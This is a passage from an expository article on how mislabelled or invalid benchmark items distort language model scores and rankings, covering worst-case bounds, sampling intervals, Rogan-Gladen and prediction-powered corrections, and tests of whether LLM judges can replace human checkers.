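The ceiling is harder to calculate when some faults make items too easy to pass. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, were broken. The best model had still passed 80.3%, more than the roughly 70% that were not broken, partly because some broken tasks had weak tests that accepted incomplete fixes. Human reviewers considered 34.1% of all tasks broken, and for 9.4% of all tasks they most often chose weak tests as the reason. Even if the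 model passed all of that 9.4% and all of the 65.9% not considered broken, its score would be only about 75%, so by the reviewers' count it must also have passed some tasks that were broken in other ways.

### The gap between two models

Suppose two models take the same test and the first has an observed lead of d. If the first model matched every bad label and the second matched none, the bad items added e to that lead. If the reverse was true, they subtracted e from it. The first model's lead on the valid items is therefore between (d − e)/v and (d + e)/v.

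If 5% of the items are bad and one model leads another by 3 points, its lead on the valid items could be anywhere from −2.1 to +8.4 points, so it could be the worse model on those items. Without further information, the order of two models on the valid items is certain only if the observed lead is larger than the share of bad items.

This worst case is usually much too pessimistic, because both models are scored on the same items. Bad items tend to lower both scores, so most of their effect cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2025), which introduced the BenchMaker system, shows that if two models do equally well on the bad items, the true lead is d/v, so a lead of 3 points becomes 3.16. The correction increases the lead and its statistical uncertainty in the same proportion, so the significance of the result doesn't change.

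*BigO(Bench)* (2025), which tests whether models can write code that meets given time and memory limits, makes a similar point by simulating label errors. It corrupted labels at random, either once for all models or separately for each. The difference between two models' scores was 1.8 to 3 times as variable when the labels were corrupted separately. Anyone who compares a 16% error rate directly with a gap of a few points between models implicitly assumes separate corruption, and so overestimates the risk that errors change the ranking.

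The same reasoning narrows the range for a single model. Suppose a model scores 90% on the door test with 80 bad pairs. If the bad pairs have no correct answer and the model guesses on them, its accuracy on the valid pairs is about (s − e/2)/v, or 93.5%. If the bad pairs have reversed labels and are no harder than the others, its accuracy is (s − e)/(v − e), or 97.6%. Researchers can therefore estimate a model's accuracy more closely if they record how the rejected items in their sample failed, as well as how many did.

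Older image benchmarks suggest that wrong labels often have little effect on how models rank. Northcutt and colleagues estimate that 5.83% of ImageNet labels are wrong. In the worst case, these errors could account for any lead smaller than 5.83 percentage points, but correcting the labels barely changed the overall ranking.

But the errors don't cancel out when they favour one kind of model. *RePOPE* (2025) corrected the labels of POPE, a benchmark that uses yes-or-no questions to test whether models report objects that aren't in an image. The wrong labels were split unevenly between "yes" and "no", and models differ in how often they answer yes. On POPE's main measure, which combines missed objects with invented ones, some of the top models fell to the bottom of the ranking after the correction. A test of certainty could have the same problem if most of its bad labels are on sentences marked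 "uncertain" and some models give that answer more often than others.

Invalid questions can also change the ranking of models whose scores are close together. Strong models score around 95% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, so a few questions can separate the best from the worst. About 5% of the questions are invalid. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom before the test was revised and second from the top afterwards.

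### Contrast sets multiply the errors

Under consistency scoring, a single bad label can make a model fail a whole contrast set. If 95% of items are valid and the errors are independent, the chance that all four items in a set are valid is 0.95⁴, or 81%. If the bad labels were reversed, a model that is always right would fail nearly one set in five.

| Valid items | Valid sets of two | Valid sets of four | Valid sets of eight |
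|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 66% | 43% |
| 95% | 90% | 81% | 66% |
| 99% | 98% | 96% | 92% |

To have 95% of sets of four fully valid, researchers would need about 98.7% of the items to be valid.

Errors within a set may not be independent. A generator that misunderstands "should" might mislabel all four items in a set about it. If every bad item shared a set with three other bad items, 95% of the sets would be valid, compared with 80% if every bad item were in a different set. Assuming independence therefore gives a share close to the worst case, and the true share could be considerably higher. The best way to find out is to have judges check whole sets and report the share in which every label is right.

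That share then replaces v in the earlier formula. If 81% of the sets are valid and a model is consistent on 75% of all sets, its consistency on the valid ones could be from 69% to 93%. If 95% of single items are valid and a model gets 75% of all items right, its accuracy on the valid ones could be from 74% to 79%. Consistency scoring therefore requires much more accurate labels to give an equally narrow range.

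Showing the same pair twice, with the sentence order swapped, doesn't multiply the errors in this way. Both presentations share one label, which is either right for both or wrong for both.

### High scores and low scores need different evidence

The same score can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. The next table gives the scores that would guarantee each of four claims about the valid items when 5% of the test's items are invalid.

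| Claim about the valid items | Result that guarantees it |
|---|---|
| The model gets at least 90% right | A score of at least 90.5% |
| Model A is more accurate than model B | A lead of more than 5 points |
| The model gets some of them wrong | A score below 95% |
| The model gets at least 10% wrong | A score of at most 85.5% |

On a test without errors, a score of 90% would be enough to support either the claim that a model does well or the claim that it fails. With 5% bad items, the first claim requires a score only half a point higher, while the second requires one 4.5 points lower. Claims that a model does well are therefore the safest of the three kinds. Claims that one model beats another are the next safest, because their worst case is severe but rare.

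Claims that a model fails at something are the most fragile, because bad items produce apparent failures even in a perfect model. The problem gets worse as models improve. Suppose 5% of the labels are reversed and a model is as accurate on those pairs as on the others:

| Share of questions the model truly gets right | Score | Share of apparent failures that are bad items |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 68% | 11% |
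| 90% | 86% | 32% |
| 95% | 90.5% | 50% |
| 98% | 93.2% | 72% |
| 100% | 95% | 100% |

When a model's error rate equals that of the labels, half of its apparent failures are spurious. If the model's error rate is lower still, a failure chosen to illustrate its weakness is more likely to be a bad item than a real mistake.

A claim that a model fails can still be sound if the model fails often enough. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) used language models to make small edits that introduced a flaw into descriptions of published experiments. The models under test had to choose the sounder version in each of 1,858 pairs, with each pair shown in both orders. From a sample checked by reviewers with graduate training in the field, Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of the pairs are valid.

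Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%. With 86% of the pairs valid, its accuracy on the valid pairs is between 74% and 91%. It therefore fails on at least 9% of them, so the paper's conclusion that the best models are still unreliable at this task holds even if Claude got every invalid pair wrong. A model that scored 88% on the same test might have failed only on invalid pairs.

### Bad items collect among the failures

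Ebadian and colleagues also compared the reviewers' verdicts with the results of three strong models. The reviewers judged 66% of the pairs that all three models got wrong to be valid, compared with 93% of those that at least two got right. For most of the rejected pairs, the reviewer agreed that the edit changed the experiment but not that it made the experiment clearly worse. Each pair had only one reviewer, so some of these verdicts are probably wrong, but the difference between 66% and 93% is large.

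A useful sign of a bad item is that better models do worse on it. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used this sign to look for bad items in seven benchmarks, based on the answers of 114 models. Item response theory is a set of statistical methods for estimating both how able each test-taker is and how each item behaves from the same answers. For each item, Land checked whether the answers fit better with strong models being more likely to get it right or more likely to get it wrong.

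Of the items the method flagged, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of those it didn't flag. Among the 200 most suspicious items, 95% were bad. So if strong models fail an item that weaker ones pass, the label is the first thing to suspect. But the method can't find a wrong label that strong models agree with, because such an item looks normal.

Truong and colleagues used simpler correlations for the same purpose, flagging questions on which a model's success had little or no positive relation to its success on the others. Experts reviewed the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks and found real faults in up to 84% of them. Some faults were in the scoring program, which, for example, accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00" as the answer to a question about prices. A validation rate based on reading the questions wouldn't cover such errors, which lower scores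 just as wrong labels do.

Filtering a test for difficulty can greatly lower its validation rate, because bad items are more common among those that models fail. Suppose 50 of 1,000 pairs have reversed labels, and researchers remove every pair on which a strong model gives the labelled answer. If the model gives the correct answer 80% of the time, 190 valid pairs and 40 bad ones remain, and the validation rate falls from 95% to 83%. If it is correct 98% of the time, 19 valid pairs and 49 bad ones remain, so most of the filtered test is mislabelled. A validation rate measured before filtering therefore doesn't apply to the published test.

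ImageNet-Hard, a set of images selected because models had failed on them, shows how much this can matter. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found that, in the part of the set that comes from ImageNet, 51% of the best model's errors were on images for which no accepted answer was correct. Over the whole benchmark, 22 models that match images with text had scored 3.7 points lower than their results on ordinary images predicted, but with corrected answers they scored 2.1 points higher than predicted.

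### Reading the failures

The share of failures caused by bad items varies too much between tests for one correction to work for all of them. Vendrow and colleagues compared the average number of mistakes models made on each benchmark before and after cleaning it. On SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic problems, the average fell from 18.8 to 4.3, so about three quarters of the apparent mistakes came from bad questions. On Winograd WSC, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, the average fell from 16.6 to 15.0, so bad questions caused only about a tenth of them.

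The obvious solution is to look at the failures, and a strong model has few enough that people can read them all. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the 676 apparent mistakes that an image classifier made on a 20,000-image part of ImageNet. A panel of five reviewed the doubtful cases and discussed any they disagreed on. In 298 cases (44%), the model's answer was correct or defensible, or the original label was at fault. The review confirmed the other 378 as real mistakes, and about 40% of those were obvious to a person.

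If the validation rate is exact, reading a model's failures is enough to determine its exact accuracy on the valid pairs. Suppose 950 of 1,000 pairs are valid and a model fails on 60. Before anyone reads the failures, its accuracy on the valid pairs could be anything from 93.7% to 98.9%. Reviewers then find that 35 of the 60 failures are bad pairs. The other 25 are real failures, so the model's accuracy is 925 out of 950, or 97.4%. The reviewers don't need to find the remaining 15 bad pairs among the model's successes, because the validation rate already gives the number of valid pairs. Doing the same for a second model gives the exact difference in accuracy between the two.

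Counting the forgiven failures as correct answers is misleading when there are many bad items, because the model keeps the credit it got for matching wrong labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* compares two ways of scoring the same model. Accepting new correct answers while keeping the old labels raised the best model's accuracy from 62.5% to 70.5%. Accepting only the corrected answers, and leaving out images that fitted none of ImageNet's categories, raised it from 64.3% to 65.3%.

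These figures imply that the model matched the original labels on about half of the excluded images, which made up 13% of the total. Guessing among ImageNet's thousand categories would be very unlikely to produce that many matches. Either some of those labels were defensible, or the model had learned to repeat the labeling mistakes.

If the failures follow a pattern, researchers can also test that pattern on new items. Vendrow and colleagues noticed that when a model was asked which of two events happened second, it sometimes named the first. They generated more questions of this form, and three models got over 85% of them wrong. A few bad labels couldn't produce a failure rate that high. If a model seems to misread "should" in a handful of pairs, researchers could write 50 new pairs with "should", check every label, and see whether the model still fails.

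## What if the check covers a small sample and the checkers make mistakes?

The calculations so far treat the share of valid items as known. A human check gives an estimate of that share, which can be wrong because the sample happens to be better or worse than the rest of the test, or because the checkers make mistakes.

### From the sample to the whole test

Suppose researchers check 100 randomly chosen pairs from the door test and 95 pass. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard way to calculate which shares are compatible with a sample, runs from 89% to 98%. Larger samples narrow it slowly:

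| Pairs checked | Pairs that pass | 95% interval for the whole test |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 76% to 99% |
| 100 | 95 | 89% to 98% |
| 400 | 380 | 92% to 97% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 93% to 96% |

The size of the whole test hardly affects how much researchers can learn from a sample, unless the sample covers a large part of the test. A sample of 100 pairs is about as informative for a test of 100,000 pairs as for one of 2,000.

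An interval this wide makes a model's score hard to interpret. If 98% of the pairs are valid, a model that scores 90% on the full set has an accuracy between 89.8% and 91.8% on the valid pairs. If only 89% are valid, its accuracy on them could be anywhere from 88.8% to 100%.

A small sample can pass a check perfectly even when many of the test's items are bad. If 17% of the items were bad, a random sample of 16 would still contain no bad ones about one time in twenty. GPT-4-Turbo's version of DROP went from 100% valid in a check of 16 questions to 88.7% in a larger one. When every item passes, dividing 3 by the number checked gives a quick estimate of the highest plausible share of bad items. The study of representational alignment described earlier found nothing wrong in 50 examples from 37,500 variants, so up to about 6% of the variants could plausibly be bad. The study checked only ten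 examples of each of its five types of equivalence, so the limit for any one type is about 26%.

These intervals assume the researchers chose the items at random and independently. The first 100 pairs from a generator are not a random sample, because they may all come from one batch or one topic. Errors that come in groups also make a sample less informative. Suppose the 100 items are 25 contrast sets of four, and the generator got one whole set wrong, so 96 items pass. If errors always spoil whole sets, the result is 24 correct sets out of 25, and the interval is 80% to 99%. Treating the items as independent would give 90% to 98%.

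Simple random sampling can also select too few items of a rare kind to estimate their pass rate precisely. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 pairs in the door test use "may" or "might" and 100 use "should". A random sample of 100 will include only about ten pairs with "should", and if seven of those pass, the interval for that group is 40% to 89%. Researchers can avoid this with stratified sampling, in which they divide the test into groups and draw a random sample from each. If they check 50 pairs from each group and 35 of the "should" pairs pass, the interval for "should" is narrower, from 56% to 81%.

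They then have to weight each group by its share of the test. The estimate for the whole test is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 70%, or 95.2%. Counting the pairs that passed, without weighting, would give 84%, because pairs with "should" make up half the sample but only a tenth of the test.

### Fresh items for a tuned prompt

Researchers rarely keep their first prompt. They check some pairs, see what went wrong, change the prompt and check again. If they report the best pass rate from these rounds, it will usually be too high. Suppose ten prompts all produce 90% valid pairs, and the researchers check 100 pairs from each. The best of the ten samples will typically have a pass rate of about 94% by luck alone, but further pairs from the same prompt will be 90% valid on average.

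The same problem affects prompts for models that filter or judge items. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) labelled 540 instances by hand and repeatedly adjusted a judge's prompt to match those labels more closely. It also set aside 108 labelled instances to test the judge further. Agreement on those 108 better predicts how the judge will do on new material.

*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a closely related mistake with data on house prices. Using the same houses to train a prediction model and to measure its errors made the errors look too small and the confidence intervals too narrow. Tuning a prompt changes much less than training a model does, so the effect is probably smaller, but it goes in the same direction.

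The safe order is to settle the prompt and the filters, generate the final test, and only then draw the sample for the validation rate. If the researchers change the prompt again because of the results, they need a new sample.

### Correcting for the checkers' mistakes

A larger sample doesn't make up for the checkers' mistakes. If they overlook half of the bad pairs, they will still overlook half when they read all 1,000 pairs.

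Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction in 1978, and Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain how it works. For test items, let p be the share that the checker accepts, q1 the chance that the checker accepts a valid item, and q0 the chance that the checker rejects an invalid one. If v is the true share of valid items, the accepted items consist of valid ones and overlooked bad ones:

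p = v × q1 + (1 − v) × (1 − q0)

Solving this for v gives the Rogan-Gladen formula:

v = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

As an illustration, suppose a checker accepts 90% of the pairs, accepts 93% of valid pairs and rejects 47% of invalid ones. The estimate is (0.90 + 0.47 − 1) / (0.47 + 0.93 − 1) = 0.37 / 0.40, so 92.5% of the pairs are valid. For 1,000 pairs, the expected numbers are roughly as follows:

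| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 860 | 65 | 925 |
| Invalid | 40 | 35 | 75 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The raw rate of 90% is too low here, even though the checker misses more than half of the bad pairs. There are so many valid pairs that the 7% it wrongly rejects outnumber the 40 bad pairs it accepts. With these error rates, the two kinds of mistake cancel out when 88.3% of the pairs are valid. If a smaller share is valid, the raw rate is too high.

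If the checker reads every pair and the researchers drop the rejected ones, the test loses 65 good pairs, and 40 of the remaining 900 (about 4.4%) are still bad. If the checker reads only a sample, the researchers can't drop bad pairs from the rest of the test, so about 7.5% of those pairs will still be bad.

The error rates belong to the whole checking procedure, including the voting rule. Suppose three such checkers judge each pair independently. A majority will accept 98.6% of valid pairs, up from 93% for one checker, but will reject only 45.5% of the invalid ones, slightly fewer than one checker would. If each checker is more likely than not to miss a bad pair, so is the majority. Requiring all three to accept would catch 85% of the bad pairs, but also reject 20% of the good ones. (The next section discusses how often a single judge notices bad items in practice.)

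### When the correction breaks down

The denominator, q0 + q1 − 1, measures how well the checker tells valid items from invalid ones. Statisticians call it Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one who accepts the same share of both kinds.

When J is close to 0, small errors in the inputs can change the estimate a lot. Suppose a checker accepts 90% of all pairs and 91% of valid ones. If the checker rejects 12% of invalid pairs, the estimated share of valid pairs is 0.02 / 0.03, or 67%. If it rejects 13%, the estimate rises to 75%, and if it rejects 11%, the estimate falls to 50%. In practice, nobody could measure a checker's error rate precisely enough to tell which estimate is right.

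In the extreme case, where a checker never rejects anything, p and q1 are both 1, q0 is 0, and the formula gives 0 divided by 0. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that with such a judge the result is 100% whatever the true rate is. Trap items with wrong labels would expose the problem.

The formula can also give an impossible estimate. If a checker with the rates in the worked case accepted 95% of the pairs, the formula would estimate that 105% were valid. That checker accepts only 93% of valid pairs, so they should never accept more than 93% of a large test. As Edwards and colleagues explain, an impossible estimate can mean that the assumed error rates are wrong or don't apply to this set. In a small sample, it can also happen by chance.

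Correcting for a test's errors can leave a very uncertain estimate, even when the test is good. Edwards and colleagues use a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. In a separate validation study, the test detected 208 of 221 infections and was negative for 31 of 32 uninfected people. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, but its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, so the true rate could still be close to zero. About four fifths of the variance comes from having only 32 uninfected people in the validation study. Checks of generated items have a similar weakness, because invalid items are usually rare and researchers have few chances to see whether a checker notices them.

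### How many careful labels it takes

To learn a checker's error rates, researchers need a *calibration sample*, a small set of carefully labeled items that the checker has also judged. The careful labels might come from several experts who discuss each pair with no time limit. Suppose the researchers draw 200 pairs at random, and the experts find 185 valid and 15 invalid. The checker accepted 172 of the valid pairs (93%) and rejected 7 of the invalid ones (47%), the same rates as in the worked case.

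With a sample of 200, the usual large-sample formula would put the valid share anywhere from about 83% to 100%, even if the researchers knew p exactly. The careful labels alone give a narrower Wilson interval of 88% to 95%, so with a checker this poor, ignoring the checker's verdicts is better than correcting them.

Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected judge beats careful human labels alone. By their formula, if 92.5% of the items are valid and the judge is equally good at recognising valid and invalid ones, it has to be right about 94% of the time to do so. They also estimated the error rates of seven language models that judged which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. None was accurate enough in that test for the corrected results to beat human labels alone, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

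### Testing whether a set is good enough

Researchers may only want to know whether the share of bad items is below some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a hypothesis test for this situation. The test was developed to certify that a language model's failure rate is below a safety limit, using a second model as an imperfect judge of its answers.

Let α be the limit, TPR the share of real failures that the judge flags, and FPR the share of good answers that the judge flags by mistake. If the failure rate is exactly at the limit, the judge will flag this share of the answers:

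α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α

Certification therefore requires the flagged share to be clearly below α′, which can be very different from α. For generated items, a failure is an invalid item and a flag is a rejection, so TPR is q0 and FPR is 1 − q1. Suppose researchers want to use the checker from the worked case to show that fewer than 10% of the pairs are bad. The threshold α′ is then 0.07 + 0.40 × 0.10, or 11%. The checker rejected 10%, only one point below the threshold.

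A poor checker increases the number of pairs such a test needs, because the checker's errors shrink the gap between the truth and the limit. In the worked case, 7.5% of the pairs are bad and the limit is 10%. With careful labels, the researchers would need about 390 pairs for a result of 7.5% to be significantly below the limit. With the checker's verdicts, those figures become 10% and 11%, and the researchers would need about 2,650 pairs to show a significant difference, even if they knew the checker's error rates exactly.

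They usually have to estimate those rates, which makes the threshold uncertain. Feng and colleagues adjust the threshold for this uncertainty, and prove that the chance of wrongly certifying a bad model stays within the chosen limit even with a small calibration sample. With this adjustment, however, a good model may fail. With the 200 careful labels above, the threshold has a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points. A simple allowance for that at the 5% level would lower the threshold from 11% to about 7.5%. But this checker rejects 7% of valid pairs, so even a test with no bad pairs would barely pass. Only additional careful labels or a better checker would help, not more verdicts from the same checker.

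To make better use of a few careful labels, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, keeping the error rates within a range that those labels make plausible. This adds a little bias but reduces random variation. It lowered the mean squared error of the estimates by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all answers alike.

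### Measuring the average error directly

Prediction-powered inference is a simpler way to use the same two sets of labels. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced it for sciences in which a program can easily predict something that is hard to measure, such as the structure of a protein. The method averages the program's labels over the large set and subtracts their average error on the small set.

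Suppose the checker accepts 90% of a very large set of pairs. In the calibration sample of 200 pairs, it accepted 180 (172 valid and 8 invalid), but 185 were actually valid. The checker therefore underestimated the valid share by 2.5 percentage points, and adding this to 90% gives 92.5%. This method gives the same estimate as before without dividing by J, so the estimate can't become extreme when the checker is poor.

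A later version, PPI++, adjusts how much weight the cheap labels get. If they are nearly worthless, it relies almost entirely on the careful ones. The table below gives the approximate margin of error (half the width of a 95% confidence interval) in percentage points, assuming 92.5% of the pairs are valid, with 200 careful labels and unlimited cheap ones.

| Method | Checker accepts 93% of valid pairs and rejects 47% of invalid ones | Checker accepts 99% of valid pairs and rejects 90% of invalid ones |
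|---|---|---|
| Careful labels only | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 9.7 | 2.0 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| PPI++ | 3.4 | 1.7 |

With the better checker, every correction roughly halves the margin. With the poor one, thousands of extra verdicts are worth very little.

Rogan-Gladen does badly in the table because it uses the calibration sample only to learn the checker's error rates, and ignores that 185 of the 200 pairs were valid. In return, the calibration sample doesn't need to have the same share of valid items as the test. Researchers could add bad pairs to measure q0 more precisely, but this would make a plain prediction-powered estimate wrong. Lee and colleagues simulated a case where half of the test answers were correct but the share in the calibration sample ranged from 25% to 75%. Only Rogan-Gladen remained unbiased. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) proposes a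 rival method but confirms this result. When the shares differed, the rival method's estimates were off by up to 14 points, while the average bias of Rogan-Gladen stayed below 0.7 points.

Researchers designed the noisy test, and adapted prediction-powered inference, for cases where language models judge other models' outputs. Even *AutoEval Done Right* (2024) uses "synthetic data" to mean data that a model has labelled, whether or not a model wrote the questions. The mathematics also works for checking generated items, but only if the items meet certain conditions.

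The careful labels have to be correct, or at least the standard that the researchers want to apply. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or have a fixed way to settle disagreements. That assumption is less reasonable for items that divide people, such as "The door should be locked", which may have no right answer for a correction to recover.

Prediction-powered inference also requires that the calibration items be a random sample from the final test and that the researchers haven't used them to tune the generator or the checker. If items come in related groups, the researchers should sample whole groups and account for the grouping when they calculate the interval. All of these methods estimate the share of bad items but can't identify them.

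### Error rates from one set may not fit another

A checker's error rates from one test can safely be reused for a later test only if the checker is just as likely to notice a bad item in both. Reusing them would save a lot of work, but a stronger generator might make fewer but subtler mistakes, and the old value of q0 would then be too high.

Trap items can mislead researchers in the same way. Suppose the traps have obviously wrong labels, and the checker rejects 90% of them but only 47% of the generator's real mistakes. If the checker accepts 90% of all pairs (p = 0.90) and 93% of the valid ones (q1 = 0.93), researchers who rely on the traps would estimate that 96.4% of the pairs are valid and that 0.4% of the accepted ones are bad. The true figures are 92.5% and 4.4%. The best traps are therefore real mistakes by the same generator, which researchers can collect while they tune the prompt.

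*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly correcting two models' scores with the same error rates can distort a comparison. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points behind. Mistral was also much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma (J = 0.09) than for Qwen (J = 0.38). Correcting both scores with a single set of error rates made the result worse, putting Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval of 19 to 49 points. PPI++ with separate calibration samples for each model put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times its true lead.

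Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and being suspicious if the values differ. This would have revealed the problem in biology but not in mathematics, where the two models were almost equally accurate and their J values were not clearly different. Even so, the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind in mathematics, with an interval that excluded zero. Researchers who compare two item generators should therefore have careful labels for items from both.

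Error rates can also differ between kinds of items within one test. If checkers notice wrong labels on "may" more often than on "should", researchers can estimate the error rates for each group and combine the results. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) developed a version of prediction-powered inference that works this way in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*. They expect it to help most when the automatic rater's accuracy varies between groups. Shen and colleagues also tried it, grouping answers by how confident the judge was, and reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. However, each group needs its own careful labels, so a small calibration sample can support only a few groups.

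A correction can remove an apparent result without establishing the opposite. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) examines an automatic scorer for interactive tests of language models. The automatic scores were 0.093 higher in the "certainty-only" condition than in the neutral one. When another rater labelled a sample of the same cases, the difference fell to 0.023, with an interval that included zero. The scorer had overstated the difference by 0.070 (interval 0.013 to 0.128), so the original result was unreliable. But the new labels were too few to show whether there was a real difference, and the study does not report an increase.

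In another comparison from the same study, the difference between the "confidence" condition and the neutral one shrank from 0.113 to 0.070, but its interval of 0.021 to 0.118 stayed above zero. So the scorer's error differed between the two comparisons, and subtracting 0.070 from each would have been wrong. The study therefore limits its conclusions to the comparisons it has labels for.

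## Can a language model replace the human checkers?

All the corrections in the previous section need some careful human labels, which are slow to collect and sometimes unavailable. According to *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, MultiBLiMP, a set of grammatical minimal pairs in 101 languages, was published without human validation. Finding even three native speakers for each language would have meant recruiting about 300 people. Having a language model check the pairs would be much cheaper and faster.

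### How well models judge grammar

Early evidence was discouraging. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked three OpenAI models whether 80 English sentences were grammatically correct. Half of the sentences broke a rule, and each model judged every sentence ten times. The models were right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They answered yes 75% of the time and often changed their answer when asked again.

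The models could answer in their own words, while the 80 people in the same study had to press one of two keys. *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (Hu, Mahowald and colleagues, 2024) gave models the same two options. The bias towards yes disappeared in every model except the oldest. Two of the original models still did little better than chance, but the newer GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 matched the intended labels more often than people did. *Reply to Hu et al* (Leivada, Günther and Dentella, 2024) objected that this reanalysis held people and models to different standards, and so overestimated the models.

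GPT-4 scored higher than people partly because people accepted some sentences that the test counts as ungrammatical. They accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work" 43% of the time, and some accepted "themselves" for a single person. Hu and colleagues argue that these answers reflect real differences between speakers, not lapses of attention. A human check is supposed to reveal such differences, and a checker that nearly always agrees with the intended label would miss them. GPT-4's higher score therefore isn't enough reason to use it as a checker.

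### The alternative annotator test

Researchers who want to use a model in place of people need some way to decide whether it is good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a procedure that compares the model with each human judge in turn:

1. At least three people and the model label the same items. Between 50 and 100 items are usually enough.
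2. The researchers set one person aside. For each item, they calculate what share of the other people gave the same answer as the model, and what share gave the same answer as the person set aside.
3. They calculate how often the model's share was at least as high as the person's (ρf), and how often the person's was at least as high as the model's (ρh). Ties count towards both.
4. They test whether ρf is significantly greater than ρh − ε. The allowance ε reflects how much cheaper the model is. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 if the people are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers.
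5. They repeat this for each person, with a correction for running several related tests.
6. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

The allowance lets a model win even if it does slightly worse than the person. Suppose both judge 100 pairs. The model agrees better with the other judges on 4 pairs, the person agrees better on 6, and they tie on 90. Then ρf is 0.94 and ρh is 0.96. With ε at 0.1, the p-value is about 0.007, which is low enough for the model to win.

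Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets, with tasks ranging from rating summaries to describing skin lesions. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. Success also varied within datasets. On the lesion images, every model they tried passed on colour features but struggled with shape features.

If nearly all items have the same answer, a model can pass the test by always giving that answer, and this weakness matters a great deal for checking items. In a dataset of summaries, the majority of experts gave the top score for factual consistency 89% of the time. Mistral-7B, a small model that also gave mostly top scores, passed the test on this aspect and did much better than models that used the whole scale.

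Judges usually accept most generated items, so a program that accepts everything could easily pass a validation check. Suppose three people check 100 pairs and all reject the same five. The program ties with each person on 95 pairs and loses on five. With ε at 0.1, its p-value against each person is about 0.012. The correction allows up to 0.027 when all three p-values are that low, so the program passes despite missing all five bad pairs.

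Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to items whose majority answer is rare. The five bad pairs would then count as much as the other 95 together, and the program would clearly fail. But with so much weight on five pairs, the sample is only about as informative as 19 equally weighted pairs. Like kappa, the correction depends on what the researchers record. If they record the position of the chosen sentence, the weights hardly differ, and a program that always picks the intended sentence passes again.

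The procedure also requires the same people to judge every item, which crowd workers rarely do. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random set of items and three human answers for each, then replaces one of the three with the model's answer. The model passes if, in at least 95% of the draws, the replacement raises disagreement by no more than a set allowance, normally 10%. The test measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is sensitive to the rare answer. In the example above, replacing one person with the program that accepts everything would lower alpha from 1.00 to 0.48, so the program would fail.

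Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets, and models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 95 if each model used its best prompt. On the one dataset with reliable correct answers, the test passed 8 of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 that were less accurate. This is good evidence that the test works when its conditions hold.

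One condition is that people agree with each other at an alpha of at least 0.2. The judges of CxMP, the test built from GPT-5's sentences, may not have met it, since their agreement was between 0.11 and 0.39. A model can also pass while making the same mistakes as the people it is compared with. A model that agrees with judges as a whole may not agree with every group of them. On a dataset about the safety of conversations, four models passed overall, but only one passed in all 13 demographic groups. A test of grammar could have a similar problem with speakers of different dialects.

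### Three models check two grammar tests

Passing such a test doesn't show what happens to a benchmark when a model decides which items to keep. Guofang Tang and Zheng Qu examined this in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, published in November 2026. They used two sets of minimal pairs whose makers had released every human judgement. One was 348 English pairs sampled from BLiMP, each judged by about 20 crowd workers. The other was the 1,693 usable pairs of QFrBLiMP, each judged by 12 native speakers of Quebec French.

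They call a pair unsupported if at most half of its judges chose the intended sentence. There were 19 such pairs in English (5.5%) and 112 in French (6.6%). An unsupported pair isn't necessarily invalid, because speakers may differ by dialect or find both sentences acceptable.

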